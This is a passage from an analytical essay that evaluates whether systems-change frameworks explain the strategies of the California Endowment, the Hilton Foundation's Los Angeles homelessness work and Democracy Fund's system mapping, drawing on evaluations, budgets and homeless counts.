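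At least one finding from the review seems to have changed what people did. FSG's *The California Endowment*, a short account of the project, reports that the Endowment and youth organisations afterwards paid more deliberate attention to young people's wellbeing. This is the consultancy's own account, but the claim is specific and follows from a specific finding.

The idea of power predated the review, though. In the winter of 2011/12, the Endowment's president, Robert Ross, argued that most social problems are "not fundamentally innovation problems but power and equity problems". Ranghelli (2018) reprints his statement in *Building healthy communities by building community power*. Keddy had spent more than 20 years as a community organiser before he joined the staff. *Redefining Expectations* (2014), an article by FSG and Endowment staff, described the strategy as aiming to build community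 power.

### The decisions, dated

In November 2016 the board approved a set of "North Star" goals, which lasted until the programme ended. The first was for people long excluded from decisions to have voice and power in them. The others covered disease prevention, schools and neighbourhoods. Kania and colleagues summarise the revised aims as building people power, implementing policies that protect health, and changing the narrative about what produces health.

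| Date | Decision or document | Distance from the six conditions (June 2018) |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | The board approves a ten-year programme that combines local and statewide work | 11 years before |
| 2010 | Launch, with four big results and ten outcomes | 8 years before |
| 2010 to 2015 | At least six successive frameworks | 3 to 8 years before |
| November 2013 | FSG's review | More than 4 years before |
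| November 2016 | The board approves goals with power at the centre | 19 months before |
| March 2018 | The University of Southern California publishes USC Dornsife's *Pivot to Power*, a study of the shift | 3 months before |
| August 2018 | The board commits itself to racial equity | 2 months after |

Only the last of these decisions could have been influenced by the published framework, and advice given to the Endowment's executives explains it better. According to Williams-Pulfer, participants in a large study of the Endowment's relations with communities had told the executives that they should do more about race, and local evaluators and the foundation's own programme staff had said the same. She also names three outside approaches that the evaluation team adopted after 2016, but the six conditions aren't among them. The three approaches concern fairness in evaluation, trust between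 funders and grantees, and group learning.

So the framework did not cause the redesign. Most likely, the cause was that residents complained and the Endowment listened, which is the explanation in nearly every account, including FSG's. Having a former organiser in charge of learning, and a president who already thought in terms of power, must have made listening easier.

### How the framework came to fit

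Kania and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the Endowment's goals mention only three of the six conditions, but add that it "has in fact worked on all six". In their account, the work on policies included more than 100 victories in the first five years, and the work on resource flows included a fund that attracted $200 million of private capital for fresh food in inner cities. The Endowment worked on power by handing some of its grant decisions to community members through the Fund for an Inclusive California, and on mental models through a campaign to persuade school principals that suspending pupils does lasting damage.

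These labels are reasonable, but they would fit the first plan just as well. It sought new policies, a shift in human services towards prevention (a practice) and wider health coverage (a resource flow). Its drivers of change added collaboration, resident power and a new narrative, which correspond to relationships, power dynamics and mental models. Someone applying the framework in 2010 could have found all six conditions in the plan that residents rejected. Residents objected to who had written the plan and how little they could change it, and a plan can address all six conditions without resolving either objection.

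A large health programme that lasts ten years will do something about laws, money, habits, relationships, authority and beliefs, whoever designs it and however well it works. If every such programme fits a framework applied afterwards, the fit doesn't help a funder decide which programme to copy.

Kania and colleagues call the programme "a useful example of multi-level systems change", and it does show readers what it looks like for a foundation to share power. They don't claim that the Endowment used their framework, but they introduce the programme as a case of how "a systems change approach" influenced the Endowment, so readers could easily take it as evidence that such an approach works. They also don't mention that the Endowment had paid FSG to review the programme. It's quite possible that FSG learned some of what went into the six conditions from this client, in which case the programme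 can help to explain the framework but can't be used to test it.

This is only weak evidence against systems thinking in general. The Endowment aimed from the start to change policies and living conditions as well as pay for services, and Keddy says he had long been curious about the mental models inside organisations. Systems ideas may have made the staff more willing to drop a plan that wasn't working, although no published account traces a particular decision to them. The method that failed was a logic model, which usually runs in one direction, from activity to result, so its failure is little evidence against methods for finding feedback loops and delays.

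### Did the money move?

The redesign changed the Endowment's stated goals and gave residents more say. Whether it changed the grants is harder to tell, because that depends on what counts as a grant for power. The California Endowment's *2010-2020 BHC Dashboard* (2020) classes 83% of all the programme's grants as "power-related", worth more than $1.4 billion between 2010 and 2019. *Pathways to Power* (2022), a study by the Center for Outcomes Research and Education (CORE), used a narrower definition that covered organising residents, encouraging people to vote, and getting them heard or into positions of power. It found about $230 million, a sixth as much. Neither figure is wrong, but with definitions this far apart, the Endowment could have relabelled many grants as power-related without changing what it funded.

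The narrower category is more useful because CORE tracked it over time. Spending per resident grew between 2012 and 2014 and then stayed roughly level. Spending on organising therefore rose at least two years before the board made power central to its goals, and it didn't rise again afterwards. Local staff and grantees seem to have changed what the money was for before the board adopted matching goals.

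CORE reports that the share of money going to organisations led by people of colour rose during the programme and came to more than half of the investment in the local communities. Together with the fund that let community members choose grants, this suggests that the Endowment changed its funding decisions as well as its vocabulary, though the decisions changed gradually and mostly before the official strategy did.

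### Policy wins

Kania and colleagues' figure of more than 100 victories covers the first five years. The Endowment's November 2020 dashboard shows more than 1,200 policy changes for the whole decade, and CORE has 1,715 changes in policies and systems. The Endowment only began collecting descriptions of these changes in 2015. The totals also combine very different changes. Young people in one community won money for a skatepark, and statewide campaigners helped win public health coverage for undocumented children, but each could count as one victory.

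The board liked the number, which was easy to grasp and kept going up. The heads of the evaluation team later admitted that it sometimes distracted the board from the aim of building power. A programme manager in Santa Ana recalled community members telling staff that they "did not feel the impact of these wins".

It's also unclear how many of the changes would have happened anyway. The California Endowment warns in its dashboard that the exercise cannot prove or quantify the programme's impact, but later states that its partners' work on schools "yielded a 50% decrease in suspensions statewide". Suspensions may well have halved, but without a comparison to similar states, nobody can say how much of the fall the campaign produced. CORE cites a separate study of the Endowment's grants for school discipline reform that found mixed results.

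The broadest assessment of the policy work is *Toward Health and Racial Equity* (2020), which the Endowment commissioned from Farrow, Rogers and Henderson-Frakes, who work with the Center for the Study of Social Policy. They interviewed 40 people, including Endowment staff, state officials, campaigners and other funders, and drew on earlier studies, but had no comparison group. Interviewees credited the Endowment with persistence on health coverage, which California extended to undocumented children in 2016 and to undocumented young adults in 2019.

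One of the more persuasive interviewees was a deputy director at the state's public health department. She said that in 2012 the department's health plan had treated social conditions such as housing and schooling as beyond what the health sector could take on directly. Five years later, the people the department consulted wanted those conditions at the front of the plan. But other large foundations were pressing the same point as the Endowment, and Farrow and colleagues say the programme was only part of a larger movement. These interviews are good evidence of how people worked together and what went wrong, but they can't show how much difference the money made.

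### Community power

CORE, which the Endowment also commissioned, did have a comparison group. Its main measure of power was voter turnout in eight elections from 2012 to 2018. The researchers compared neighbourhoods in the 14 communities with those in the rest of California, giving more weight to the ones that resembled the programme's neighbourhoods. They adjusted for unemployment, home ownership, race and knowledge of English, and tested whether turnout was higher where the Endowment had spent more on organising in the previous two years.

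It was, and by a lot. The table gives CORE's predictions for turnout and for some of the other outcomes it studied.

| Outcome | With no investment | With investment of $50 a head ($75 for health care) |
|---|---|---|
| Turnout in presidential election years | 50.4% | 58.5% |
| Turnout in midterm years | 37.1% | 39.9% |
| Pupils in poorer schools with a caring adult there | 62% | 64% |
| Pupils in poorer schools who take a meaningful part in school life | 50% | 49% |
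| Overcrowded homes, where half of residents are immigrants | 11.9% | 11.2% |
| Adults who delayed health care because of cost | 12% | 11% |
| Adults with no usual health care provider | 24% | 24% |
| Adults in excellent or very good health, by their own account | 49% | 50% |

The reported link between grants and turnout is almost too strong to be credible. A journal version of the voting analysis, published in 2023, found the strongest link in 2012, when each extra dollar per adult was associated with 0.31 percentage points more turnout. At that rate, $50 per adult would raise turnout by more than 15 points. Most of the grants paid for things like leadership training, youth councils and community events, rather than for getting people to the polls. Part of the link is more likely to exist because the Endowment gave more to places where capable groups were already mobilising people, or because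 other funders were backing the same groups. CORE had no data on other funders' spending and cautions that its results show association, not cause, although it writes in its headings that the programme "helped improve" turnout.

If turnout in the best-funded communities was already rising before 2010, less of the increase could be attributed to the grants. Data from earlier elections would have helped to check this. The state database that CORE used goes back to 1994, but the analysis begins in 2012, two years after the launch.

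The timing also makes it hard to credit the redesign. The strongest result dates from 2012, when the Endowment was still working with the four big results and the ten outcomes. Taken at face value, it supports paying for community organising, which the Endowment was already doing under the plan that residents disliked. It doesn't show that the 2016 goals made the organising more effective.

In richer and poorer schools alike, more investment was associated with a slightly weaker sense among pupils that they took a meaningful part in school life. CORE treated that sense as a sign of agency, meaning control over what happens to them, which makes this the school result closest to the idea of power. Although the researchers chose the measure themselves, they argue, plausibly, that it depends mostly on how individual teachers run their classes, which the grants rarely touched.

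### Health

For a health foundation, the last three rows of the table matter most, and they are the weakest. CORE had health data only for whole counties. Los Angeles County contains three of the 14 communities, but most of its nearly ten million people live outside them. A large improvement in Boyle Heights could be undetectable in the county average, and the county could improve for unrelated reasons. Between 2012 and 2018, the share of people who rated their health as excellent or very good fell in the counties where the Endowment worked. CORE claims that more investment was associated with a slightly higher share than the county would otherwise have had. The Affordable Care Act was also greatly changing access to care across California during these years.

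A midpoint study by the University of California, Los Angeles, looked at the communities themselves. According to CORE, the share of people without insurance fell more there than in comparison communities during the first five years, and residents were more likely to stay at the same address. They were no more likely to have a usual source of care. This is probably the best evidence that the programme improved access to health care, though it again covers the period before the redesign. Insurance can also help people become healthier, but it doesn't guarantee that they will.

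The four big results would have made a fairer test, since the Endowment chose them in advance. CORE's usual-provider figure can't measure the first, a regular source of care for every child, because it comes from a survey that interviews only adults. CORE had no suitable data on childhood obesity. The Endowment had good reasons to stop imposing its own targets on communities, but it could have let residents set the priorities while still measuring obesity, attendance and violence in the 14 places. It would then have known, after spending $1.8 billion, whether the results it originally hoped for came about.

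Nobody has yet tested the full theory either, which is that money builds power, power changes policy and policy improves health. CORE wanted to check whether health improved most where power had grown most, but its data on health and power covered different areas and years. The programme probably helped people organise and get insured, but nobody knows whether it made them healthier.

### What the Endowment funds now

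The Endowment kept the strategy it had arrived at. Williams-Pulfer lists three goals for the years after 2020: people power, "reimagining" public institutions, and a health system that covers everyone. An article published by Grantmakers In Health describes the aim for this decade as a "robust and intergenerational power-building ecosystem" across California by 2030. By this the Endowment means a network of organising groups and the lawyers, researchers and trainers who support them. It plans to build the network by supporting grassroots organising and strengthening existing groups. In its 2020 dashboard it was also considering more multi-year funding and more core (general operating) support. On its website, the Endowment still calls the importance of community power its main lesson from the programme, and says that this "wasn't our initial hypothesis".

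The new aim has a date, which improves on several of the old frameworks, but it has no numerical target. The Endowment could say how many organising groups should be able to cover their own costs by 2030, or how much voter turnout and insurance coverage in the 14 communities should have risen by then. Residents could choose the measures this time.

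## Homelessness in Los Angeles

*The Water of Systems Change* uses another Californian case to show how much relationships can achieve. The Conrad N. Hilton Foundation has funded work on homelessness in Los Angeles since 2004. According to Kania and colleagues, the city controlled housing, the county controlled social services, and the two "had never worked together". The foundation got their staff talking, and they agreed on a joint plan. The city then issued a $1.2 billion bond for 10,000 homes, and the county raised its sales tax to provide $355 million a year for services. Kania and colleagues write that the effect of these new relationships "dwarfed" the foundation's grants.

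The homes were to be permanent supportive housing, which combines a subsidised flat with services such as mental health care. It is meant for chronically homeless people, who typically have a disability and have been without a home for a long time. Both measures needed two thirds of the vote. The bond, Proposition HHH, got 76% in November 2016, and the sales tax, Measure H, got 69% the following March. When the paper came out in June 2018, the bond had not yet produced any finished homes, so the paper could report how much money had moved but not what it had achieved.

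### Who got the city and county to cooperate

The city and county of Los Angeles had worked together on homelessness before 2015. They had jointly created the Los Angeles Homeless Services Authority (LAHSA), which ran the region's first homeless count in 2005. From 2011, their departments also belonged to a group of public and private funders that the Hilton Foundation had helped to create. But people involved in drafting the two governments' matching plans in 2015 called that cooperation "unprecedented", which suggests that it differed from the earlier efforts.

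The foundation paid the research company Abt Associates to find out how the two measures came about. The resulting history, *Proposition HHH / Measure H* (2018), gives many causes. The 2015 count, up 12% in two years, alarmed officials. The county held 18 policy summits, two senior city officials led the drafting of the city's plan, and polls showed that homelessness had become voters' top concern. The history credits the foundation with important early investments but doesn't mention it in the account of how officials drafted the plans. Many observers told Abt that the measures would have failed a year or two earlier.

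Abt's annual evaluation, which the Conrad N. Hilton Foundation (2018) published a month before the history, gives the foundation more credit. It rates the foundation's impact on political will as "strong", through both its staff and its grants. A senior programme officer took part in many of the county's strategy groups, and staff held small private meetings where officials and charities could talk openly. However, the evaluators found that the foundation's impact on public funding came through its grants and not its staff's direct engagement. One grantee, the charity United Way, wrote policy briefs for the plans and ran much of the voter outreach, including about 100,000 handwritten postcards for the bond. The grants paid for much of the relationship-building, which Kania and colleagues contrast with the grants.

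The "strong" ratings are limited evidence. Foundation staff approved the evaluators' indicators, and the evaluators relied heavily on interviews with people who had worked on the plans. They also could not observe what would have happened in Los Angeles without the foundation.

Even a small contribution to passing the two measures would make the foundation's grants look like a bargain, however. *Evaluation of the Conrad N. Hilton Foundation Chronic Homelessness Initiative* (Brown, Fiore and colleagues, 2016), another report by Abt, says the foundation awarded $64 million in 58 grants between 2011 and 2015. The measures were expected to raise about $4.75 billion over ten years. If the grants made it two percentage points more likely that both would pass, the expected gain was $95 million, and the grants also paid for housing and services. But the measures raised taxpayers' money, which had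 other uses, so the value of the grants depends on what that money bought.

The six conditions did not influence any of this. "Systems change" was already one of the foundation's three funding areas in its first five-year programme, and over those years it shifted its emphasis from individual housing projects towards changing how the whole region funded and allocated housing. Its funding decisions changed well before 2018. FSG may have had some influence in another way, since Brown and colleagues quote research that it presented in August 2010 on the lack of collaboration between the county and its cities, but the foundation's board had approved the strategy six months earlier. As with the California Endowment, FSG was describing a case it had already worked on.

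### What the bond bought

The City of Los Angeles' *Proposition HHH Quarterly Report* (2026) lists an original and a final cost for each building. By those figures, the cost per home across the nine buildings in the first year's plan rose 24%, from about $427,000 to about $529,000. The largest overrun was at SP7 Apartments, where the cost of 100 homes rose from $35.0 million to $57.1 million. Another building, with 26 homes for young people, opened more than five years after the city committed the money.

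The city controller, an elected auditor, reviewed the programme in 2019 and 2020 and found that costs were high and the timetables were too slow for such an urgent problem. The controller's *The Problems and Progress of Prop. HHH* (2022) found that both had got worse. The average cost of a home under construction rose from $531,000 in 2020 to almost $597,000 in 2021, partly because the pandemic had made lumber and other materials more expensive. One planned building was expected to cost $837,000 per home. Most of the homes were studios or one-bedroom flats. Only 1,142 homes were ready by December 2021, five years after the vote.

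By the end of 2025 the city had spent $1.099 billion, and 6,374 of the 8,630 planned homes were finished. The ballot measure had promised 8,000 to 10,000 supportive homes within ten years, but about a fifth of the homes in the programme are ordinary affordable housing. The city says its target of 10,000 also included homes that other funds would pay for, so Kania and colleagues were wrong to expect all of them from the bond.

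The number of homes stayed fairly close to the plan even though costs rose so much, because the bond paid only about $134,000 per home, or 23% of the cost. Developers raised the rest from private sources and other public programmes. Those public programmes had to cover much of the overrun. Their budgets are limited too, so some homes elsewhere may have gone unbuilt, which the bond's accounts wouldn't show.

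### Why the counts kept rising

LAHSA normally counts homeless people every January. The figures below come from Abt Associates for 2016 and 2017, CALÓ News (2026) for 2019, the Los Angeles City Controller for 2020, HeySoCal's *2025 count shows 2nd straight homelessness decrease in LA area* (2025), and, for 2026, LAist's *After 2 years of declines* (2026). The city's 2016 figure is calculated from LAist's statement that the number has risen 59% since then.

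| Count | Los Angeles County | City of Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 46,874 | about 28,400 |
| 2017 | 57,794 | – |
| 2019 | 58,936 | – |
| 2020 | – | more than 41,000 |
| 2025 | 72,308 | 43,699 |
| 2026 | 73,040 | 45,194 |

The small rises in 2026 are within the margin of error, but the rise over ten years is not. The performance of the bond-funded homes can't explain most of that longer rise, because about three quarters of the city's increase had happened by January 2020, when the bond had produced only one finished building, with 62 homes.

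The number of homeless people is also a stock, which rises when more people enter than leave. LAist reports that the region's services found permanent housing for 23,532 people in 2025, and that for each person housed, about 2.3 newly homeless people sought help. That is roughly 54,000 newly homeless people in a year, more than eight times the number of homes the bond had produced in nine years. Many of them will have found housing on their own, or the count would have risen sharply.

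Chronic homelessness followed the same pattern during the foundation's first programme. Brown and colleagues report that more than 18,000 chronically homeless or otherwise vulnerable people moved into supportive housing from 2011 to 2015, over 6,000 of them with the help of the foundation's grantees. Yet the number of chronically homeless people rose by nearly 5,000 over the same period, to 14,058. If everyone housed had been chronically homeless, at least 23,000 others must have become chronically homeless. Some of those housed were only at risk, however, so the real figure is less certain.

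Judging the effect of the homes requires an estimate of what the count would have been without them. The foundation's evaluators wrote that chronic homelessness would "likely have been much higher" without its support, but they gave no estimate. A rough estimate for the bond can assume that four fifths of the finished homes are supportive and that each houses one person who would otherwise be homeless. On those assumptions, the city's 2026 count would have been about 5,100 higher, or 11%, without the supportive homes. The true effect could be larger, since some homes house families. It could also be much smaller, because some tenants would have found housing anyway and the other public money in these buildings might have housed people elsewhere.

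Brown and colleagues argued that the rising numbers did not mean the strategy was failing, and that they showed the new systems were "needed more than ever". The first point is fair, for the reasons above. The second would let the foundation claim support from any result, since a falling count would also have been taken as success. A forecast of the count with and without the programme, written down in 2011, would have been a better test.

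Some evidence suggests that large-scale funding can reduce homelessness in Los Angeles. Between 2014 and 2015, after the federal government and local leaders invested heavily in housing for veterans, the number of homeless veterans in the city fell by 32%. Abt Associates reports that the decline helped persuade officials to seek more money for other homeless people. But much of the veterans' housing came through rent vouchers, which can be used without waiting for new housing to be built.

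### Delays, stocks and flows

Several factors that limited results in Los Angeles match entries on Meadows's list that the six conditions leave out. The matches in this table are again an interpretation.

| Obstacle | Nearest entry on Meadows's list | Nearest of the six conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Three to four years or more between funding and moving in | Delays | None |
| More people becoming homeless than the system could house | Material stocks and flows | None |
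| Very few empty flats to rent | Buffers | None |
| High costs that cause delays, which raise costs further | Amplifying loops | None |
| Wage, labour and accessibility rules that add to costs | Rules | Policies |
| Neighbours who oppose new buildings | Paradigm | Mental models |

The delay did the most obvious damage. In late 2015, LAHSA estimated that the city was short of 13,086 homes and shelter beds for homeless people, which helped set the size of the bond. The buildings finished in 2021 took an average of 3.4 years from the city's funding commitment, and the controller expected those still in progress to take 4.3 years. By January 2020, when almost none of the new homes had opened, the city had about 12,600 more homeless people than in 2016, an increase nearly as large as the original shortage.

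The bond's design added to the delay. The city usually committed its share first, then gave developers up to two years to find the rest. The controller noted that expensive projects take longer because they have a bigger gap to fill, and that longer projects cost more to carry. Meadows ranked amplifying loops like this one well above subsidies as places to intervene. A bigger subsidy per home could weaken the loop, though it would pay for fewer homes at first. The city now seems to be trying this. According to LA Council Watch's *Affordable and Permanent Supportive Housing* (2026), an unofficial summary of council business, the city has raised its loan limits to between 30% and 80% of a project's cost, partly to reduce financing delays.

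Buffers help explain why vouchers couldn't simply replace construction. In late 2016 only 2.4% of rental homes in Los Angeles were vacant, the second-lowest rate among the country's 75 largest metropolitan areas. One person told the evaluators that finding a landlord who would take a voucher could take a year. A foundation could correctly list vouchers under resource flows and still miss that there were few homes where people could use them.

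The six conditions better explain opposition from neighbours. In 2016 a city councilman proposed supportive housing on public land in Venice, a wealthy beach district, and more than a year later residents still hadn't agreed on how to use the site. Similar disputes broke out in Boyle Heights and Temple City. Voters had accepted that homeless people should have homes, but many didn't want those homes nearby. This fits Kania and colleagues' warning that new money needs to come with a change in beliefs. The conditions partly explain the cost per home, since much of it comes from wage and building rules, which belong under policies.

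From 2016, the foundation's own strategy listed the flow of people into chronic homelessness as one of four drivers of the total, although its goal was only to understand the problem and look for solutions. Its evaluators warned that new buildings would probably not meet the need, "nor meet it quickly enough", and advised the region to model its homelessness system, including how long people stayed homeless. This is close to the advice Forrester and Meadows would have given. The warnings appeared in January 2018, five months before *The Water of Systems Change*, which omitted them from its account of the work in Los Angeles.

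### Did the obstacles lie elsewhere?

A defender of the 2018 paper could say that the relationships did all that anyone could expect. They helped to produce two plans and two taxes, but goodwill between a mayor and a county board cannot bring down rents. Long Beach Post's *Homelessness declines in Greater LA, bucking the increase seen in Long Beach* (2025) reports that the region is short of more than 485,000 affordable homes. California abolished its local redevelopment agencies in 2011, removing an important source of money for building affordable housing. More recently, funding for a temporary rent subsidy programme fell from $240 million to $123 million in a year, and LAHSA partly blames this for the 2026 increase.

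Political support has also lasted. In 2024, after years of bad headlines about homelessness, county voters approved Measure A, a half-cent sales tax that LAist says should raise about $1 billion a year. The number of beds for homeless people in the region grew from about 34,500 in 2016 to 69,600 in 2025. Without the added beds, more people would probably be sleeping outside.

Much of this defence is right. It is unreasonable to judge a foundation's work on relationships by the total number of homeless people in the county. But the city and county had control over some of the obstacles. City officials chose a bond partly because private polling suggested it would do better with voters than other options. Bonds pay for buildings, not for services or running costs, so this choice tied the money to a slow way of helping people. The city could have bought more existing buildings, as the controller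 recommended, or taken money back from stalled projects. It declined to take money back partly because it feared damaging its relationships with developers.

The relationship between the city and county is now also under strain. Fox 11's *LA homelessness rises in 2026 count* (2026) reports that the city is developing its own homelessness system to replace LAHSA, which it has relied on for 30 years. The county has set up a separate department, which completed its first full quarter in March 2026 (LA County Department of Homeless Services and Housing, *Quarterly Report*, 2026). The city and county may still cooperate, but LAHSA, the joint agency that predated the foundation's work, is losing its central role.

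Foundations can also try to shorten delays directly. In San Francisco, the charity Tipping Point committed $100 million in 2017 to halving chronic homelessness. One result was Tahanan, a supportive housing building. Tipping Point's *Evaluation* (2024) reports that it went up faster and cost less per home than similar buildings. Abt Global's *LA's Approach to Homelessness Vouchers Shows Promise* reports that the Hilton Foundation has put more than $10 million into helping people use housing vouchers. The money supports case workers and incentives for landlords, so that people with vouchers spend less time looking for a flat.

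## Strategies built on system maps, and strategies that do without prediction

Feedback loops and delays, which the six conditions leave out, are central to a method from the philanthropy of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and his wife Pam. The Omidyar Group's 2017 workbook, *Systems Practice*, takes a team from a question about a problem to a map of the loops behind it, and then to a strategy. One of the teams that helped develop the method was at Democracy Fund, a foundation Omidyar set up to strengthen American democracy. Its staff drew maps before the board approved their strategies, so the framework came early enough to influence what the foundation funded, unlike in the two Californian cases.

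### From a question to a map

The Omidyar Group recommends mapping for aims like preparing children for healthy and happy lives, where people disagree about the causes and conditions keep changing. The method isn't meant for problems like running a vaccination campaign, where the team knows what causes the disease and what prevents it, and can plan in the ordinary way.

The team first describes the healthy system it would like to see one day, its "guiding star", and usually a goal for the next five to ten years, its "near star". It then writes a framing question about why things are as they are, such as what accounts for the current state of American households' finances. The question shouldn't assume an answer. For example, asking how principals could be better placed to improve their schools assumes that principals are the solution.

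Team members next write down the forces that help or hinder the system, one per sticky note, and group them into themes. They keep the six to eight most important themes and list the causes and effects of each. When an effect leads back to its own cause, they have found a loop. A team at Omidyar Network, the couple's investment firm, drew this one about poor households and banks:

*more mistrust of banks → more people without adequate banking → more financial stress → customers less attractive to banks → banks less responsive to their needs → more mistrust of banks*

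Two of the five links reverse the direction of change: more stress makes customers less attractive, and less responsiveness increases mistrust. The two reversals cancel out, so a rise in mistrust leads to a further rise, and the loop amplifies change. A loop with an odd number of reversals counteracts change. For example, burning more fossil fuel shrinks the reserves, smaller reserves raise the price, and a higher price reduces use.

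An amplifying loop can also run in the direction a funder wants. If a bank started serving poor customers well, mistrust would fall, more people would open accounts, their finances would improve, and banks would have more reason to serve them. The funder tries to change one link and hopes the change will spread around the loop and reinforce itself.

How much the loop matters depends on how strong its links are. In an invented example, better service lowers mistrust by 10 points, and each trip around the loop lowers it further, by 1 point, then 0.1, and so on. The total fall is about 11 points, so the loop adds little. If the second fall were 8 points, the third 6.4, and so on, the total would be 50. The two loops would look identical on a map, which marks each link only with a plus or a minus. They would behave differently in Forrester's computer models, because the equations in those models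 contained numbers.

A finished map usually has 15 to 30 loops arranged around a central one. The Omidyar Network team had to cut its map down from about 60, which the associate in charge found overwhelming. A mapping team then shows its draft to experts and people affected by the problem, and revises it. Mapping and the search for leverage that follows take a small internal team two to four weeks of work. With many outside participants, they take nine to eleven weeks of work, spread over six months to a year.

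### From a map to a strategy

To find leverage, the team hangs a large print of the map on a wall and marks promising places. The Omidyar Group suggests looking for places that are frozen, have energy for change, could go either way, are already improving, or affect many others. These criteria cover almost everything on a map, so the team has to do most of the choosing later.

For each promising area, the team writes a "leverage hypothesis", a chain of if-then statements with a reason for every step. Humanity United, another foundation in the group, wrote one about preventing wars. It reasoned that if it supported people who study the risk of violence, they would develop better tools for detecting it, because a lack of support was holding them back. Better tools would give peacebuilders more time to act before a crisis. The peacebuilders' successes would attract money for prevention, and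 their organisations would gradually stop moving from one crisis to the next.

Writing out the reasons exposes weak steps and shows how much has to go right. If each of the four steps had a 70% chance of following from the one before, the whole chain would have a 24% chance. The workbook doesn't require such estimates. Team members rate each hypothesis from low to high for impact and feasibility, largely by intuition, and note which of their assumptions have been tested. They then rate how well each hypothesis fits their organisation and usually pick two to four areas.

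This improves on FSG's worksheet, which has no such step for choosing. The ratings still leave out cost, and the workbook doesn't cover which existing grants the new strategy should replace. But teams can use the method for hard decisions. The Omidyar Network team used it to decide whether its initiative should exist at all.

The finished strategy is at most two pages long. For each step, the team writes a question to test it, such as how far an activity led to the expected outcome, and decides what evidence would answer that question. After three to six months of work, the team revises both the map and the strategy. The steps are labelled short-, mid- and long-term, though dates would make them easier to check.

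### Democracy Fund's maps

Democracy Fund became independent of Omidyar Network in 2014 and spent about two years on mapping and strategy. In 2016 its board approved three long-term initiatives on elections, governance and the "public square", which includes the news media.

The elections map began with a workshop in December 2014 and grew to 11 loops. One of them concerns what Democracy Fund calls gamesmanship. When politicians change voting rules for their party's benefit, or seem to, the parties stop cooperating and even neutral improvements stall. Because of this loop, staff looked for reforms to fund that both parties could accept, such as better voter registration systems and help for election officials with planning and technology.

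The workbook's sample goals for an election system include modern voter registration and closely resemble Democracy Fund's own goals. If the team wrote its goals before it drew the map, as the method prescribes, the map may have confirmed what the team already wanted to do.

The map of Congress has three main loops. In the first, Congress can't keep up with the demands on it, so the public grows dissatisfied and many people disengage. The loudest partisans remain, and they make Congress work even less well. In the second, close competition for control pushes the parties further apart. In the third, members of an unpopular Congress campaign against Washington and cut spending on their own staff. They then depend more on outside experts, who are often donors too, and the public becomes still more dissatisfied.

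From this map, staff chose two leverage points: the capacity of members and their staff, and the way Congress deals with constituents. Grants went to TechCongress, which places technology experts in congressional offices, to a Pew programme that brought together House chiefs of staff from both parties, and to the OpenGov Foundation, which was planning a digital service for Congress. Most of this work addressed the third loop. Partisan competition appears in much of the map, but the team had decided in advance to look for changes that wouldn't require "a wholesale reinvention of American politics".

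The map influenced at least one project. The OpenGov Foundation's director said that studying it led his organisation to see how neglected constituent engagement was, and to start work on how offices process voicemail. The map's influence on Democracy Fund's overall direction is harder to judge, because Democracy Fund was building on the Hewlett Foundation's earlier work on Congress and began making grants in this area in 2015, before the board had approved the strategy. The map probably helped Democracy Fund select grants within a field it had already entered.

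Three of the foundation's staff summarised a two-year evaluation of the process in *Systems Thinking* (Stanford Social Innovation Review, 2017). They reported that mapping had deepened their understanding, strengthened their theories of change and given them a shared language. It had also been slow, complicated and expensive, and hard on an organisation with new staff. The maps helped them see where to act, but not how to act or what Democracy Fund in particular could contribute, both of which a funder would need to know before making a grant.

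### What followed in Congress

In 2019 the House of Representatives set up a Select Committee on the Modernization of Congress. Over four years the committee made more than 200 recommendations, on subjects from staff benefits to information technology, and the House then replaced it with a permanent subcommittee. *Field Building for Congressional Reform* (2024), a guide from Democracy Fund's sister organisation, Democracy Fund Voice, credits the committee's creation partly to groups from across the political spectrum that had campaigned for it. Nearly all the groups in an informal network of reformers testified before the committee, which cited their work in its reports.

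One of the biggest gains, better pay for congressional aides, surprised staff at the two organisations. They had assumed it was politically out of reach because members hate to look as if they are spending lavishly on themselves. The Congress map links tight budgets and low pay to high turnover and inexperienced staff, so the analysis had found the right place to intervene. But feasibility is one of the things the method leaves to intuition, and here the organisations misjudged it. Because the funders had supported many groups working on different problems, some of them were ready when the politics changed.

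These results come from the funder's own account, which doesn't estimate what would have happened without the grants. They also fall short of the goal. The map is called "Congress and Public Trust", but Democracy Fund Voice doesn't report that public trust in Congress has risen, and it says Congress still has a long way to go to become a highly effective legislature.

### What became of the maps

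The 2016 presidential election disrupted the strategies when they were less than a year old. In 2018 a Democracy Fund staff member wrote that the foundation had not been fully prepared for the flood of disinformation, the attacks on the press or the breaking of democratic norms. The foundation created a more flexible fund for investigative journalism, civil rights and government oversight, and brought together pollsters and academics to study voters' views. It also revised the Congress map to cover oversight of the president in more detail, so staff were still using the map, at least for a while. As late as May 2020 the foundation published a new map of the power of the big internet platforms.

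Democracy Fund made a deeper change in 2021. Democracy Fund (2024) describes its early outlook as bipartisan and incremental. It had expected broad political support to make reforms last, and decided that this hadn't happened. It gave up bipartisanship, which had been one of the reasons for its choices on elections, and adopted a strategy to transform the political system. The grants for Congress's capacity no longer fitted that strategy. According to Democracy Fund Voice's *A Funder's Resource for Congressional Capacity*, the two organisations stopped making them, probably in 2023, though they were proud of the results and believed the work should continue. In 2024 the foundation gave nearly $4 million to groups studying or promoting structural changes such as proportional representation.

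Democracy Fund has since reorganised again. It announced that it would streamline four programmes and 11 initiatives, and cut staff to free more money for grants (Democracy Fund, 2025). *Embracing Our Responsibility to Adapt and Evolve* (Democracy Fund, 2026) describes the new programmes, which cover community organising, resistance to abuses of power, and the redesign of institutions. Neither announcement mentions system maps.

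The foundation had clearly changed what it funded, mainly, it seems, because its leaders' values and their view of American politics had changed. They couldn't have used the Congress map to decide whether to reinvent the political system, because its makers had set out to find improvements that didn't require reinventing it.

In May 2025 two of the foundation's strategists, Glaisyer and Ruedy, questioned the assumption behind this kind of planning. Writing with a colleague, they said American social-change organisations were used to developing strategies for fairly resilient systems with relatively predictable patterns. They argue that when a system may be collapsing, funders need to experiment and change course quickly, and decide whether they are protecting people, slowing the damage, disrupting the old order or building what comes next.

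### Two ideas of how systems change

In *Passing in the dark* (2024), Jewlya Lynn and Julia Coffman argue that foundations often disagree, without noticing, about how systems change. Lynn is a consultant, and Coffman worked at the Center for Evaluation Innovation, which published the history of the California Endowment's evaluation work. They describe two mental models. In the more common one, "systems dynamics", which goes back to Forrester and Meadows, a funder picks leverage points and predicts what will happen. In the other, "systems emergence", the funder tries things in neglected or promising parts of the system and follows what grows. The comparison below draws on their summary of the article, *Making Visible Philanthropy’s Hidden and Conflicting Mental Models for Systems Change*.

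| | Systems dynamics | Systems emergence |
|---|---|---|
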